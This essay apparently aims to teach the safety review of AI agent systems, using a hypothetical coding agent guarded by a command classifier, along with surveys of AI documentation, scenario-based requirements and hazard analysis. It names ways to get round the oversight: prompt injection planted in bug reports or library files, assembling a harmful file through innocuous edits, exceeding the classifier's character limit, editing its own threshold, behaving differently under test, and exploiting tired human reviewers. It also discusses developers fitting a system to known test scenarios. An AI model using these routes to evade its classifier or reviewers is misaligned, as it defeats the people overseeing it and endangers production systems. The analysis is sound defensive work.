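Suppose a company has a coding agent that proposes 200,000 commands a day. A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous commands, checks each one. Flagged commands wait for a person to review them. The rest run in a workspace, an isolated computer that can still reach some of the company's production systems, which its customers depend on. This company and all the details below are hypothetical.

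The components view shows that a command goes from the agent's model to the classifier, and from there either to a queue or straight to the workspace. A log records everything. The diagram shows that every command goes through the classifier before it reaches the workspace, but also that the classifier is the only automatic check, since nothing examines a command once it has started to run.

The data-flow view is less reassuring, for two reasons. First, the agent's model receives bug reports written by customers, along with engineers' requests and the company's source code, so anyone who can file a bug report can put instructions in front of the model. Second, the classifier receives each command without the earlier commands or the contents of any file that the command runs. The agent could build a harmful test file through a dozen ordinary-looking edits, then propose the command that runs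 the tests, and the classifier's input would be the same as for a routine test run.

The harm the file could do depends on the workspace's permissions. The workspace holds an access key that lets it release new code to the billing service and read the customer database, because engineers wanted the agent to repair urgent faults. The network blocks its access to every other production system. The components view shows the workspace as a single box, without any of these details.

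The deployed configuration records the system's numerical settings. The classifier gives each command a risk score from 0 to 1, and the system holds any command that scores 0.8 or more. To save money, the system sends the classifier only the first 2,000 characters of each command. If one command in a thousand is longer than that, 200 commands a day run after an incomplete check, even though the components view correctly shows them all passing through the classifier.

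The company built the agent's model and the classifier from the same starting model, so the two may share blind spots. It then trained the classifier on commands that human engineers had typed in earlier years, so the classifier may miss dangerous commands from the agent that are of a kind no human engineer ever typed. The components view shows the models as two separate boxes, and only the training view gives a reviewer a reason to look for either problem.

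According to the oversight view, engineers work through the queue during office hours. They see each command and its score, but not the task it belongs to. Any engineer can stop an agent working on their own task, but only the platform team can stop all agents at once. Both kinds of stop prevent new commands but don't end programs already running in the workspace.

A reviewer can find the worst problem only by following a single route through several views. A stranger's bug report reaches the model, the model builds the test file, the classifier passes the command that runs it, and the workspace's key gives access to the billing service. Because the classifier passes the command, it never enters the review queue, which nobody watches at night anyway. The views therefore need to use the same names for the parts, so that a reader can tell that the workspace in one view is the same as the workspace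 in another.

### Three errors that partial descriptions invite

An accurate description can still lead its reader to the wrong conclusion. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a partial or simplified picture as if it were enough to judge the whole. They describe three such errors besides configuration drift, in which a system changes after the review.

Portfolio blindness means examining only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system. Advanced AI developers run many systems, including previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A company with a coding agent might let its infrastructure team use an older version that has full administrator access and no classifier. Even a perfect description of the main agent would leave that version out. A reviewer can reduce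 the risk by asking for a list of all systems that use the same models or can access the same resources, even if each gets only one line.

Another error is to assume that a system is safe because each of its parts is safe. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but still enables harm as part of an agent that makes many tool calls in a row. The opposite assumption can also be wrong, because strong controls may keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies. In the coding agent's case, each edit is harmless on its own, the test program runs tests as it should, and the access key has a legitimate purpose, so separate reviews of the classifier, the test program and the key could all find no problems.

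The remaining error is describing the product but not the infrastructure behind it. A company may protect its public service well but neglect the computers where it trains models and stores their weights (the numbers that make up a trained network). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the product's filters. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. The coding agent has a smaller version of this problem. Its threshold of 0.8 is a line in a settings file, and if that file is in a code repository the agent is allowed to edit, the agent can switch off its own check.

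Brundage and colleagues conclude that confident judgements about risk require examining the whole company. They support this with reasoning and examples rather than a count of reviews that went wrong, and such an examination costs far more than a review of one system. A narrower review is still worth having if the description names the neighbouring systems and infrastructure it leaves out, along with any conclusion that depends on them. For the coding agent, one entry might read, "We assume that only the platform team can edit the settings file."

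### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

AI developers already publish several standard kinds of document, but most of them don't describe a system's design. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, proposes a document modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components, which list operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's datasheet records why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected it and what it is suitable for. This helps a reviewer with part of the training view, but even a complete set of datasheets for a system's components wouldn't show how those components connect.

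Model cards describe the trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as short documents that state a model's intended uses and measured performance, so that people would be less likely to use it in contexts it isn't suited to. A model card for the coding agent's classifier might report its accuracy on several kinds of command. It would have no obvious place for the fact that the classifier never receives the files those commands run, because that is a property of the system around the model.

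A system card can provide useful evidence for a safety argument without showing how the system's parts connect. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards alongside major releases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes them as covering catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. They mostly report what a model can do and tends to do, and few of the published evaluations test the full agent with its tools and surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues add that system cards often omit the methods of outside testers and sometimes their names.

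Only a minority of the formats researchers have proposed for AI documentation cover whole systems. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, collected 37 proposed frameworks and classed eight as being about systems and 18 as wholly or partly about data. According to their table, seven of the eight system proposals included a worked example and the other had no evaluation, so none of those papers tested its format with practitioners. Winecoff and Bogen also found little direct evidence that documentation improves how companies manage risk. The case for describing whole systems rests mainly on examples like the battlefield review, where better documents exposed specific flaws.

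### What developers publish

The AI Agent Index is the most detailed survey of public documentation for AI agents. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 widely used general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025 and looked for 45 pieces of information about each. They used public sources and correspondence with developers, and ran no tests of their own. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Most of the gaps were about safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty (56%), compared with about 8% of the other entries.

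Safety information was missing most often for business software (66%), compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat assistants. Claude Code was the only agent with public information for all eight safety entries. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing.

Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper lists two, so it is not entirely clear what qualifies. Either way, the great majority of agents had only documents about the underlying model or nothing comparable.

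Some entries correspond closely to the views a design reviewer needs. Nine agents had a documented sandbox or similar isolation, which belongs in the permissions view. For human oversight, 20 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that act autonomously had none. Some business platforms offered only a way to stop every agent at once. Twelve agents gave users no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when they reached a limit.

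An empty entry means that the researchers found no public information, not that the safeguard is missing. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Winecoff and Bogen similarly note that a company may have thorough internal documents and publish none of them. An outside reviewer with confidential access might fill many of the gaps in a week. Reviewers can best use the index as a list of what to ask for. It also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, such as the hypothetical coding agent, so it doesn't show how well companies document those.

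For some products, no single company could write all six views. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build agents for tasks such as updating customer records. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer decides which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues observe that the platform provider can't foresee every use and that the customer can't inspect the model. HubSpot names the firm that tested its defences but doesn't disclose the methods or results. A reviewer of one of these agents would need documents from all three companies, and someone would have to check that the documents fit together.

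*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 transparency indicators, from the data used to build each company's main model to the model's effects on society. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Scores fell partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. The team also had to gather the information itself for six companies, whereas all the companies in the 2024 edition submitted reports. But some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it had used for training in 2024, but not in 2025.

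The companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, which both belong in the training view, and about how people use the models after release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a reader can't tell how much of a good test score comes from material the model had already seen. This index measures openness about a company's main model, so a high score doesn't mean a reader could trace a command through a particular product.

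Surveys of model cards show a similar imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's outputs. The word "architecture" can mislead design reviewers, because in a model card it refers to the internal structure of the neural network and not to the arrangement of filters, tools and people around it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier studies that found the same pattern, with much more information about how developers built a model than about its limitations and how they evaluated it.

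Information missing from a model or dataset card is sometimes published in another document. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined what the developers of 26 code-writing models had disclosed about 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. Existing standards for model and dataset cards address 14 of those aspects, but for ten of the 14, the fullest disclosure was in technical papers. None of the 26 model cards had the carbon emissions field filled in, although some of the papers contained evidence about emissions. A developer could save reviewers a lot of searching by providing a one-page index that lists each question and the document containing the answer.

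### Decisions and measurements

A learned model has a design that can be described, even though nobody programs its behaviour directly, because people made many decisions that shaped that behaviour. They chose a starting model, included some data and removed other data, rewarded certain behaviour, and picked one of several trained versions for release. These choices fit the standard's definition of architecture, which covers the principles behind a system's design and evolution as well as its structure.

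A developer needs to record such decisions when it makes them. Winecoff and Bogen point out that nobody can work out the development process just by examining the finished parts, and that reconstructing it later may be very difficult. If the coding agent's company kept no record of the commands it used to train the classifier, a reviewer could not tell from the classifier itself that those commands all came from humans.

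There are even more decisions around the model. Brundage and colleagues list system prompts, filters, the rules that send a request to one model or another, sources of outside information, tools, memory, usage limits and monitoring thresholds. Somebody chose each of these or accepted a default. For the coding agent, the division between what people decided and what they have to measure looks like this:

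| Part | Decisions a developer can write down | Properties that need measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | Training stages, data sources, rewarded behaviour, available tools | How often it proposes a dangerous command, with and without an attacker's influence |
| Classifier | What it receives, its threshold, its character limit, its training data | What share of dangerous commands it misses, and whether it misses the same ones as the agent's model |
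| Human reviewers | Who they are, when they work, what they see | How often they approve something they should have stopped |
| Workspace | Access keys, network rules, what a stop command ends | Whether the agent can find a route that nobody intended |

A reviewer needs both columns. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, which makes 20 a day, and that tests on individual commands show the classifier missing 5% of dangerous ones. If a fraction *d* of commands is dangerous and the classifier misses a fraction *m* of those, the number of dangerous commands that run each day without human review is

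200,000 × *d* × *m* = 200,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 1.

A design description can't provide either fraction. But the data-flow view shows that the 5% doesn't apply to commands that are dangerous because of a file's contents, since the classifier never receives the file. If four of the 20 dangerous commands are like this, all four will probably run, along with 5% of the other 16, making 4.8 a day. Further tests on individual commands would make the 5% more precise, but would not show that the true figure is almost five times as high.

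## Stating safety requirements as testable scenarios

Reviewers can judge a requirement only if it specifies an event and what has to happen next. Nobody at the coding agent's company would test commands that run a harmful file unless a requirement called for it, and a requirement that the agent "shall be safe" doesn't call for any particular test. No test result could refute it either. *System Quality Attributes*, a section of a textbook on software architecture, points out that any system is easy to change in some ways and hard to change in others, so the word "modifiable" alone is uninformative. Similarly, the coding agent may be safe when a customer files a muddled bug report but unsafe when a customer hides instructions in one.

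### The six parts of a scenario

A quality-attribute scenario is a requirement in six parts. The table defines them and fills them in for an attack on the coding agent.

| Part | What it states | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what causes the event | An outsider who contributes to an open-source library that the company copies into its repository |
| Stimulus | The event itself | The model reads a file in that library with text telling it to delete the billing service's production database |
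| Artifact | What the event acts on | The whole agent, including its model, classifier, review queue and workspace |
| Environment | The conditions at the time | Normal operation, at any hour, with the production access key present |
| Response | What the system should do | Block the command and tell a person |
| Response measure | The observable quantity that decides whether the response was good enough | The alert arrives within 60 seconds, and the command runs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts |

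The source matters because the right response may depend on it. An agent may be right to delete a test database when an engineer asks, but never because of an instruction in a stranger's file. *System Quality Attributes* treats the artifact as less important because it is almost always the whole system. The artifact deserves more attention for AI, since a developer could test the model alone and report the result as if it applied to the whole agent.

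The textbook also distinguishes general scenarios, which could apply to any system, from concrete ones about a particular system. "An outsider's text tells an agent to destroy data" is general, and reviewers can keep such sentences as a checklist. To make one concrete, they need the design description. In this case, the workspace's key cannot delete a database directly, but it can release new code to the billing service, and that code could delete the service's records. The scenario therefore has to cover any command that leads to the deletion, including one that looks harmless but runs a harmful file.

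Reviewers can reject part of this design without running a trial. Engineers watch the review queue only during office hours, so an alert at three in the morning reaches nobody within 60 seconds. The block and the alert also both depend on the classifier, so if it allows the command, the command runs and no alert is sent.

The word "attempt" still needs a definition. It could mean each task in which the model reads the planted text, or only those in which the model then proposes the deletion. Under the first definition, if the model proposes a harmful command with probability *q* and the classifier misses that command with probability *m*, the command runs with probability *q* × *m*. With the 5% miss rate from the company's tests, *q* must stay below 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Under the second definition, the classifier alone would have to miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 proposed deletions. Without an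 agreed definition, the developer and the reviewers could both quote "1 in 10,000" and mean requirements that differ by a factor of hundreds.

### A small utility tree

Kazman and colleagues call scenarios about the finished system in operation use-case scenarios, those about expected changes growth scenarios, and those about extreme changes exploratory scenarios. A small utility tree for the coding agent could contain all three:

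| Branch | Scenario | Type | Importance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: planted instructions | The database attack described above | Use-case | High | High |
| Safety: honest mistakes | An engineer asks the agent to clear old test data, the agent selects production data by mistake, and the command waits for approval every time | Use-case | High | Medium |
| Usefulness: interruptions | On an ordinary day, the classifier holds fewer than 1 in 200 harmless commands | Use-case | Medium | Medium |
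| Ease of change: new models | The company replaces the agent's model and repeats every safety scenario before any engineer uses the new one | Growth | High | Low |
| Safety: heavy load | The workload rises tenfold, to two million commands a day, and no flagged command runs without review | Exploratory | Medium | High |

Kazman and colleagues prefer three grades to a numerical scale because they found that stakeholders could not reliably make finer distinctions. The usefulness branch belongs in the tree even in a safety review, because without it the company could satisfy every other row by holding all 200,000 commands a day, more than any team of engineers could review properly.

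### How many trials the response measure demands

The response measure also determines how much evidence the developer has to supply. The equation that bounded the charity agent's leak rate, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, also shows how many independent trials without a failure the developer needs. To support a rate below *p* with 95% confidence, the number must satisfy

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.0001, the right-hand side is 29,955.8, so the developer needs 29,956 trials without a failure. At five minutes each, the trials would take 104 days if run one after another, or about 25 hours if run in parallel on a hundred copies of the system.

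If one trial fails, the developer would need about 47,400 trials in total to support the same bound, and about 63,000 if two fail. Everyone has to agree on the stopping rule beforehand, because a developer who can keep adding trials until the results look good has more than a 5% chance of passing a system that should fail. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the system has changed, and the count starts again from zero.

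The zero-failure rule can also reject systems that meet the requirement. A system that fails once in 20,000 attempts has half the allowed failure rate, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing all 29,956 trials. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 attempts has a 26% chance of being rejected. A developer with a reasonably safe system may therefore do better to plan more trials and allow a few failures.

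Repeated trials of the same text may not be independent. A developer could write 300 planted texts and run each one about a hundred times. If the outcome depends mostly on the wording, this is closer to 300 independent trials than to 30,000, and 300 trials without a failure support a bound of only about 1% on the failure rate. A reviewer should ask how many different texts, tasks and repositories the trials covered, as well as how many trials there were.

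### When the trial count misleads

The bound holds only if the trials resemble real use, and attackers look for texts that the trials left out. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, point out that a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once and may be able to tailor the attack to a particular defence. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, even an attacker who learns nothing from failure has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 6,900 attempts. An attacker who finds a text that works half the time needs very few attempts, and the average over the developer's texts does not show whether such a text exists.

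The sample utility tree that Kazman and colleagues published has a similar weakness. It requires credit card transactions to be secure 99.999% of the time, which would allow about five minutes of insecurity a year. That may be tolerable if the minutes fall at random, but not if a thief can choose when they occur.

Trials can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The signs in GPT-5.5's written reasoning suggested it might. A model could resist planted text throughout the trials but follow it more often in ordinary work. Running the trials on copies of real tasks, with the same tools and kinds of files, makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

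For attacks, a better response measure is the effort spent looking for a failure. The requirement might be that a team of specified skill, with full knowledge of the classifier and four weeks to work, finds no text that triggers the deletion. This still doesn't give a probability, and a more skilled team might succeed. The trial count remains useful for honest mistakes, such as confusing test data with production data, because nobody is searching for the system's weakest point.

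The company could also change the design so that the requirement no longer depends on a rate. If it removed the key's permission to release code, the attack would fail whatever the model proposed. Instead of 30,000 trials, reviewers would then need proof of what the key allows. Doshi and colleagues argue for this approach wherever even a small chance of harm is unacceptable. They want a separate part of the system to check each tool call before it runs, so that safety does not depend on the model following a rule.

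### From scenarios to machine-learning tests

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where ATAM began, has adapted scenarios for testing machine-learning models. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) converts the parts of a scenario into the parts of a test. The source and stimulus become the test data and its origin. The response and its measure become a measurement and a condition for passing. The environment becomes the context testers must reproduce, such as a failed input or a surge of data.

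Their example is a hypothetical app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. One scenario requires the model to name the flower correctly at least 90% of the time in every section of the garden, so the test needs photographs from each section. In another, the model should do as well with a slightly blurred photograph as with a sharp one, and testers create three sets of images with different amounts of blur. A third requires the model to run on the garden's cheap loan devices, using no more than 30% of the processor and 512 megabytes of memory.

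The pass condition for blurred photographs would be a poor model for a safety test because it requires equal success rates and checks them with a test of statistical significance. A small set of photographs will rarely produce a significant difference, even if blur substantially lowers the success rate, so treating "no significant difference" as a pass rewards the developer for testing less. A safety requirement should state the largest acceptable difference and call for enough trials to rule out a larger one.

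The conversion also leaves out the artifact, because Brower-Sinning and colleagues always test a model. A test of the coding agent's model could measure how often it proposes the deletion, but not whether the classifier stops the command or the alert arrives in time. A test of an AI system needs an entry for the artifact that lists the exact versions, settings and permissions being tested.

The institute built the method into MLTE, an open-source tool for planning and recording tests of machine-learning models. Several teams in one organisation adopted it after many of their models had failed during integration or in operation. They reported that it led data scientists to think beyond accuracy, uncovered more requirements, and caught failures before models went into use. This feedback is informal, and Brower-Sinning and colleagues give no failure rates from before and after adoption and no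 comparison with teams that didn't use the tool.

### Quality models for machine learning

A quality model is a standard list of the properties that people should consider when they write requirements. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) built one from 163 attributes in three international standards and two earlier studies. They merged duplicates, discarded attributes that testers can assess only in a complete system, and ended with 30 in seven categories.

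Lewis and colleagues then surveyed 22 people from a government technology centre, a research institute and a large industrial organisation. The respondents gave 128 answers when asked which properties they tested. About 19% of the answers concerned accuracy and closely related measures, and the next most common properties each accounted for about 6%. The researchers take this as confirmation that testing concentrates on the quality of predictions.

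The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. Four out of five answers named something else, and the question asked, in effect, what people "do (or should)" test, so the answers mix what people test with what they think they should test. The ratings of the 30 attributes are more relevant to safety. Respondents disagreed most about the "responsible AI" category, which includes risks to health and safety, and this category received the most ratings of "not important" to test. They judged resistance to malicious use the hardest attribute to test. An outside reviewer therefore can't assume that a developer's test plan will include the scenarios that matter most for safety.

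Sorting the attributes may be the most useful part of this work for a design review. A supplier can show that a model gives repeatable answers, but only someone with the complete agent can show that the agent doesn't delete a database. When one company supplies the model and another builds the agent, this distinction determines which company should give the reviewer the evidence.

### Safety as a quality attribute

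Architecture reviewers were slow to take up safety, although their field already knew about it. The Software Engineering Institute's report on quality attributes (SEI, 1995) had a safety chapter on identifying and analysing hazards. Five years later, Kazman and colleagues published ATAM's standard descriptions of performance, modifiability and availability. They were also working on usability and security, but neither set included safety.

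In *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* (2021), Kochanthara, Rood and colleagues still found no architecture method suitable for assessing the functional safety of vehicles that drive in a platoon, where automated vehicles follow one with a human driver. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. ATAM, the most mature method they found, did not include functional safety among its attributes and had no systematic way to break a scenario down into requirements for individual components.

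They devised their own method, which starts from hazardous events. Each event combines a hazard, a mode of operation and a situation, such as brake failure in economy mode on a motorway. From these events they derived 31 requirements, 16 by considering a single vehicle and 15 by considering the platoon. They explain the need for both with a simpler case, in which one vehicle automatically follows another. If the leader's acceleration sensor fails, the leader must not send false readings to the follower. Nobody would notice this danger by studying either vehicle alone.

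The researchers then searched the design of an experimental vehicle for 13 well-known safety measures, such as a regular signal showing that a component is still working. The design met six of the 31 requirements, and four of the project's architects agreed with the result. The vehicle was an unfinished prototype built on a small electric car, so the low score is weak evidence about cars on sale. But the study shows that reviewers can check a design against safety requirements one at a time, once someone has derived them.

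Textbooks have since filled part of the gap. *Software Architecture in Practice* (Bass, Clements and Kazman, 2021) has a chapter on safety and gives a general scenario for each quality attribute it covers. A general scenario helps people write a requirement properly, but they still have to think of the hazard. In an ATAM review, they do so mostly by brainstorming.

### Finding scenarios through hazard analysis

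Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Older methods mostly examine what happens when a component fails. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, examines how the system's controls could allow harm even if every component works as intended. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that STPA suits software, which rarely breaks but often does something unsafe in the setting where it is used.

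The analysis has four steps. Analysts first list the losses to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows what can give orders to what, and what information comes back. Next, they check every order, called a control action, for four ways it could be unsafe. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen.

One control action in the coding agent's design is the classifier's order to hold a command for review. The third step produces entries like these:

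| Way of being unsafe | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| The order is missing when the system needs it | The classifier lets through a command that releases harmful code |
| The order itself causes harm | The classifier holds a command that would have stopped a faulty release |
| The order comes at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence | The hold arrives after the command has started to run |
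| The order ends too soon or lasts too long | An urgent repair waits all night in a queue that nobody is watching |

A group brainstorming about planted instructions would probably find the first entry but could easily miss the second and fourth, where the safety mechanism causes the harm.

In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) sorts the possible explanations into four classes, which give four scenarios for the missing hold. The classifier may have all the information it needs and still score the command too low. It may lack information because the command is over 2,000 characters long or runs a file the classifier never receives. It may order a hold that never reaches the workspace. Or the workspace may receive the order and run the command anyway. If a developer's documents don't cover one of these classes, a reviewer can ask the developer to address it.

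Thomas illustrates the value of this with the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed after its legs unfolded during descent. The movement made the footpad sensors vibrate and send a brief signal. The computer treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The sensors and the computer both met their specifications, but the software had no requirement to keep the engines on unless there was an active landing signal. A safety assessment focused on component failures had missed this omission. Thomas reports that the more formal procedure often reveals unknown flaws, but that its extra steps and rules take longer to teach.

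Google has used STPA on ordinary software. In an article published by USENIX, its engineers describe a program that automatically reduced the computing resources reserved for a service when the service seemed to be using too little. In 2021, the program received an incorrectly low usage figure for an important service. It delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it sent no alert, and the cut then caused a major outage. The engineers had put much more care into the calculation than into the information it relied on. They report that later analyses found hundreds of scenarios and took a few engineer-weeks each.

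These accounts come from people who developed or adopted the method. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies compare it with older methods, and that many of those published have weaknesses, such as inexperienced STPA teams.

### Hazard analysis for AI systems

AI developers have published little evidence of doing anything similar. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a company's internal AI agent and concluded that the method can find causes that an unstructured discussion may miss. Academic work is also fairly new. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA into a guideline for AI developers, found surprisingly little empirical work on analysing hazards across whole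 AI systems.

Doshi and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar and emails the other participants. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to the user's colleagues. Each tool works correctly, and no attacker is involved.

To find such problems in advance, Doshi and colleagues list everyone the agent affects, what each person values, and the loss that would follow if the agent disregarded it. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. The other participants value prompt notice, so a late message is also a loss. They derive requirements from these losses, then rewrite the requirements as rules a computer can enforce. For instance, every change to an event must be followed directly by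 one email to each participant, and no email may contain details that should be kept private from its recipient.

They tested the idea on a formal model of the agent, using a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is stronger evidence than a sample of trials, but it covers only the model and sequences up to that length. It also assumes that every piece of data is correctly labeled, for example as "private". On a real system, a reviewer would have to check the labels and confirm that the agent cannot bypass the rules.

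### Too many situations to list

The main objection to stating requirements as scenarios is that nobody can list enough of them for a general-purpose system. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent partly because precise safety requirements are difficult to write for an agent that can do almost anything. One respondent to Lewis and colleagues' survey described the possible failures of machine-learning systems as "potentially uncountable". Even a long list can miss an important requirement. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where an experienced team using an older method, HAZOP, recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement to close a gas valve. The omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

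Listing hazards is more manageable than listing situations. Google explains that STPA looks for ways control actions could put a system in an unsafe state, instead of listing every event that might trigger an outage. Strangers can write an unlimited number of bug reports, but the coding agent can harm production only through the few actions its access key allows. Reviewers can check each of those actions against the four ways a control action can be unsafe.

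This method works best for systems with narrow permissions. A chat assistant mainly answers questions, and whether an answer is harmful depends on the question, which can vary endlessly. Reviewers can list the hazards, such as detailed help with a weapon, but they can only test a sample of the questions. The method also can't find a hazard in anything missing from the control structure. If nobody mentions the infrastructure team's older agent, which has administrator access and no classifier, even a flawless analysis will miss it.

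Having outside reviewers write scenarios guards against a developer choosing situations its system handles well. Reviewers have different experience and no launch date to meet. They may want to use AI to produce more scenarios, and Mylius expects a structured method to make that easier. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applied STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis, found that the tool had hazards, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Outside reviewers would give such a tool documents from the company under review, so a person should check for hazards it left out.

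Reviewers can also withhold some scenarios from the developer. Otherwise the developer may adjust the system until it passes the known ones, without making it safer in general. Suppose the reviewers write 400 scenarios and divide them at random, giving 200 to the developer in advance and keeping the rest. If the system later passes 198 of the shared scenarios but only 176 of the withheld ones, the reviewers have good reason to think the developer has fitted the system to the shared scenarios. Dividing the scenarios at random makes it unlikely that the withheld ones were simply harder.

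If reviewers withhold every detail of a failed scenario, engineers won't know what to fix. Reviewers can instead tell them which hazard the system failed to control and withhold only the scenario's exact wording. Reviewers also need to know where the trials run. If they run on the developer's computers, the logs may contain every withheld scenario, and the reviewers will need new ones for the next version.

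## Recording tradeoffs and rejected alternatives

The coding agent's design description gives the classifier's threshold as 0.8, and one requirement is that the classifier hold fewer than 1 in 200 harmless commands. Someone who has read both still doesn't know why the company chose 0.8, what another threshold would have caught, or how many harmless commands it would have held. A tradeoff analysis provides this information by identifying the decisions that safety depends on most and recording what the company gave up in making them.

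Quality attributes such as speed, availability and security affect one another through the parameters they share. Barbacci, Carriere and colleagues (1998) observed in *Steps in an Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* that specialists in each attribute had developed their own calculations and usually worked separately, which made these connections easy to overlook.

### Sensitivity and tradeoff points in an AI system

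The classifier's threshold is a sensitivity point, because the number of dangerous commands that run depends heavily on it. It is also a tradeoff point, because a stricter setting costs engineers more time. The coding agent has several other tradeoff points:

| Design parameter | What improves if the company increases it | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each command that the classifier receives | Detection of danger late in a long command | Cost and delay |
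| Workspace permissions | Urgent repairs to the billing service | The harm that one missed command can do |
| Detail in the log | Investigation of incidents | Privacy of customers whose records the agent reads |

Some sensitivity points involve hardly any tradeoff. For example, stopping the agent from editing its own threshold has almost no downside. A reviewer who finds such a point can ask the company to fix it. Reviewers need numbers to assess the points that do involve a tradeoff.

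### Choosing the classifier's threshold

Suppose again that 20 of the agent's 200,000 daily commands are destructive, and that the company is comparing its current threshold with a looser one of 0.95. Engineers spend two minutes checking each command the classifier flags.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive commands caught | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless commands wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
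| Destructive commands missed each day | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms each day | About 2,000 | About 200 |
| Checking time each day | About 67 hours | About 7 hours |

Each day, the strict setting catches three more destructive commands but takes 60 more hours of work, or 20 hours for each extra command caught. That time is justified if the command would have erased the billing records, but not if it would have deleted a scratch file. The strict setting also fails the company's requirement because it holds 1 in 100 harmless commands.

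These catch rates don't apply to commands that run a harmful file. If four of the 20 do that, the classifier would miss a total of 4.8 commands at the strict setting and 7.2 at the looser one. Letting the classifier read the files could then prevent more harm than any change to the threshold.

Anthropic has published measurements of a similar choice for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether each risky action can go ahead without a person's approval. Its fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Anthropic also uses a second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%.

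Anthropic also gives the sizes of its test sets, so readers can judge how precise these figures are. The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions, but the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

### When checkers get tired

So far, the comparison assumes that engineers stop every dangerous command the classifier flags. If the classifier catches a fraction *c* of the 20 destructive commands and the engineers stop a fraction *r* of those, the number that run each day is

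20 × (1 − *c* × *r*).

Suppose three engineers each spend seven hours a day on the queue. At the looser setting, they have almost six minutes for each command, and about one command in 14 is dangerous. At the strict setting, they have 37 seconds, and only about one in 106 is dangerous. If they stop 90% of the dangerous commands in the queue at the looser setting but only 60% at the strict one, 5.6 destructive commands run each day at the looser setting and 8.6 at the strict one. The looser setting lets fewer destructive commands run whenever the engineers' success rate at the strict setting is less than about 84% of their rate at the looser one.

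Attention can apparently fall much further than this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Testers rejected 13.6% of these dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

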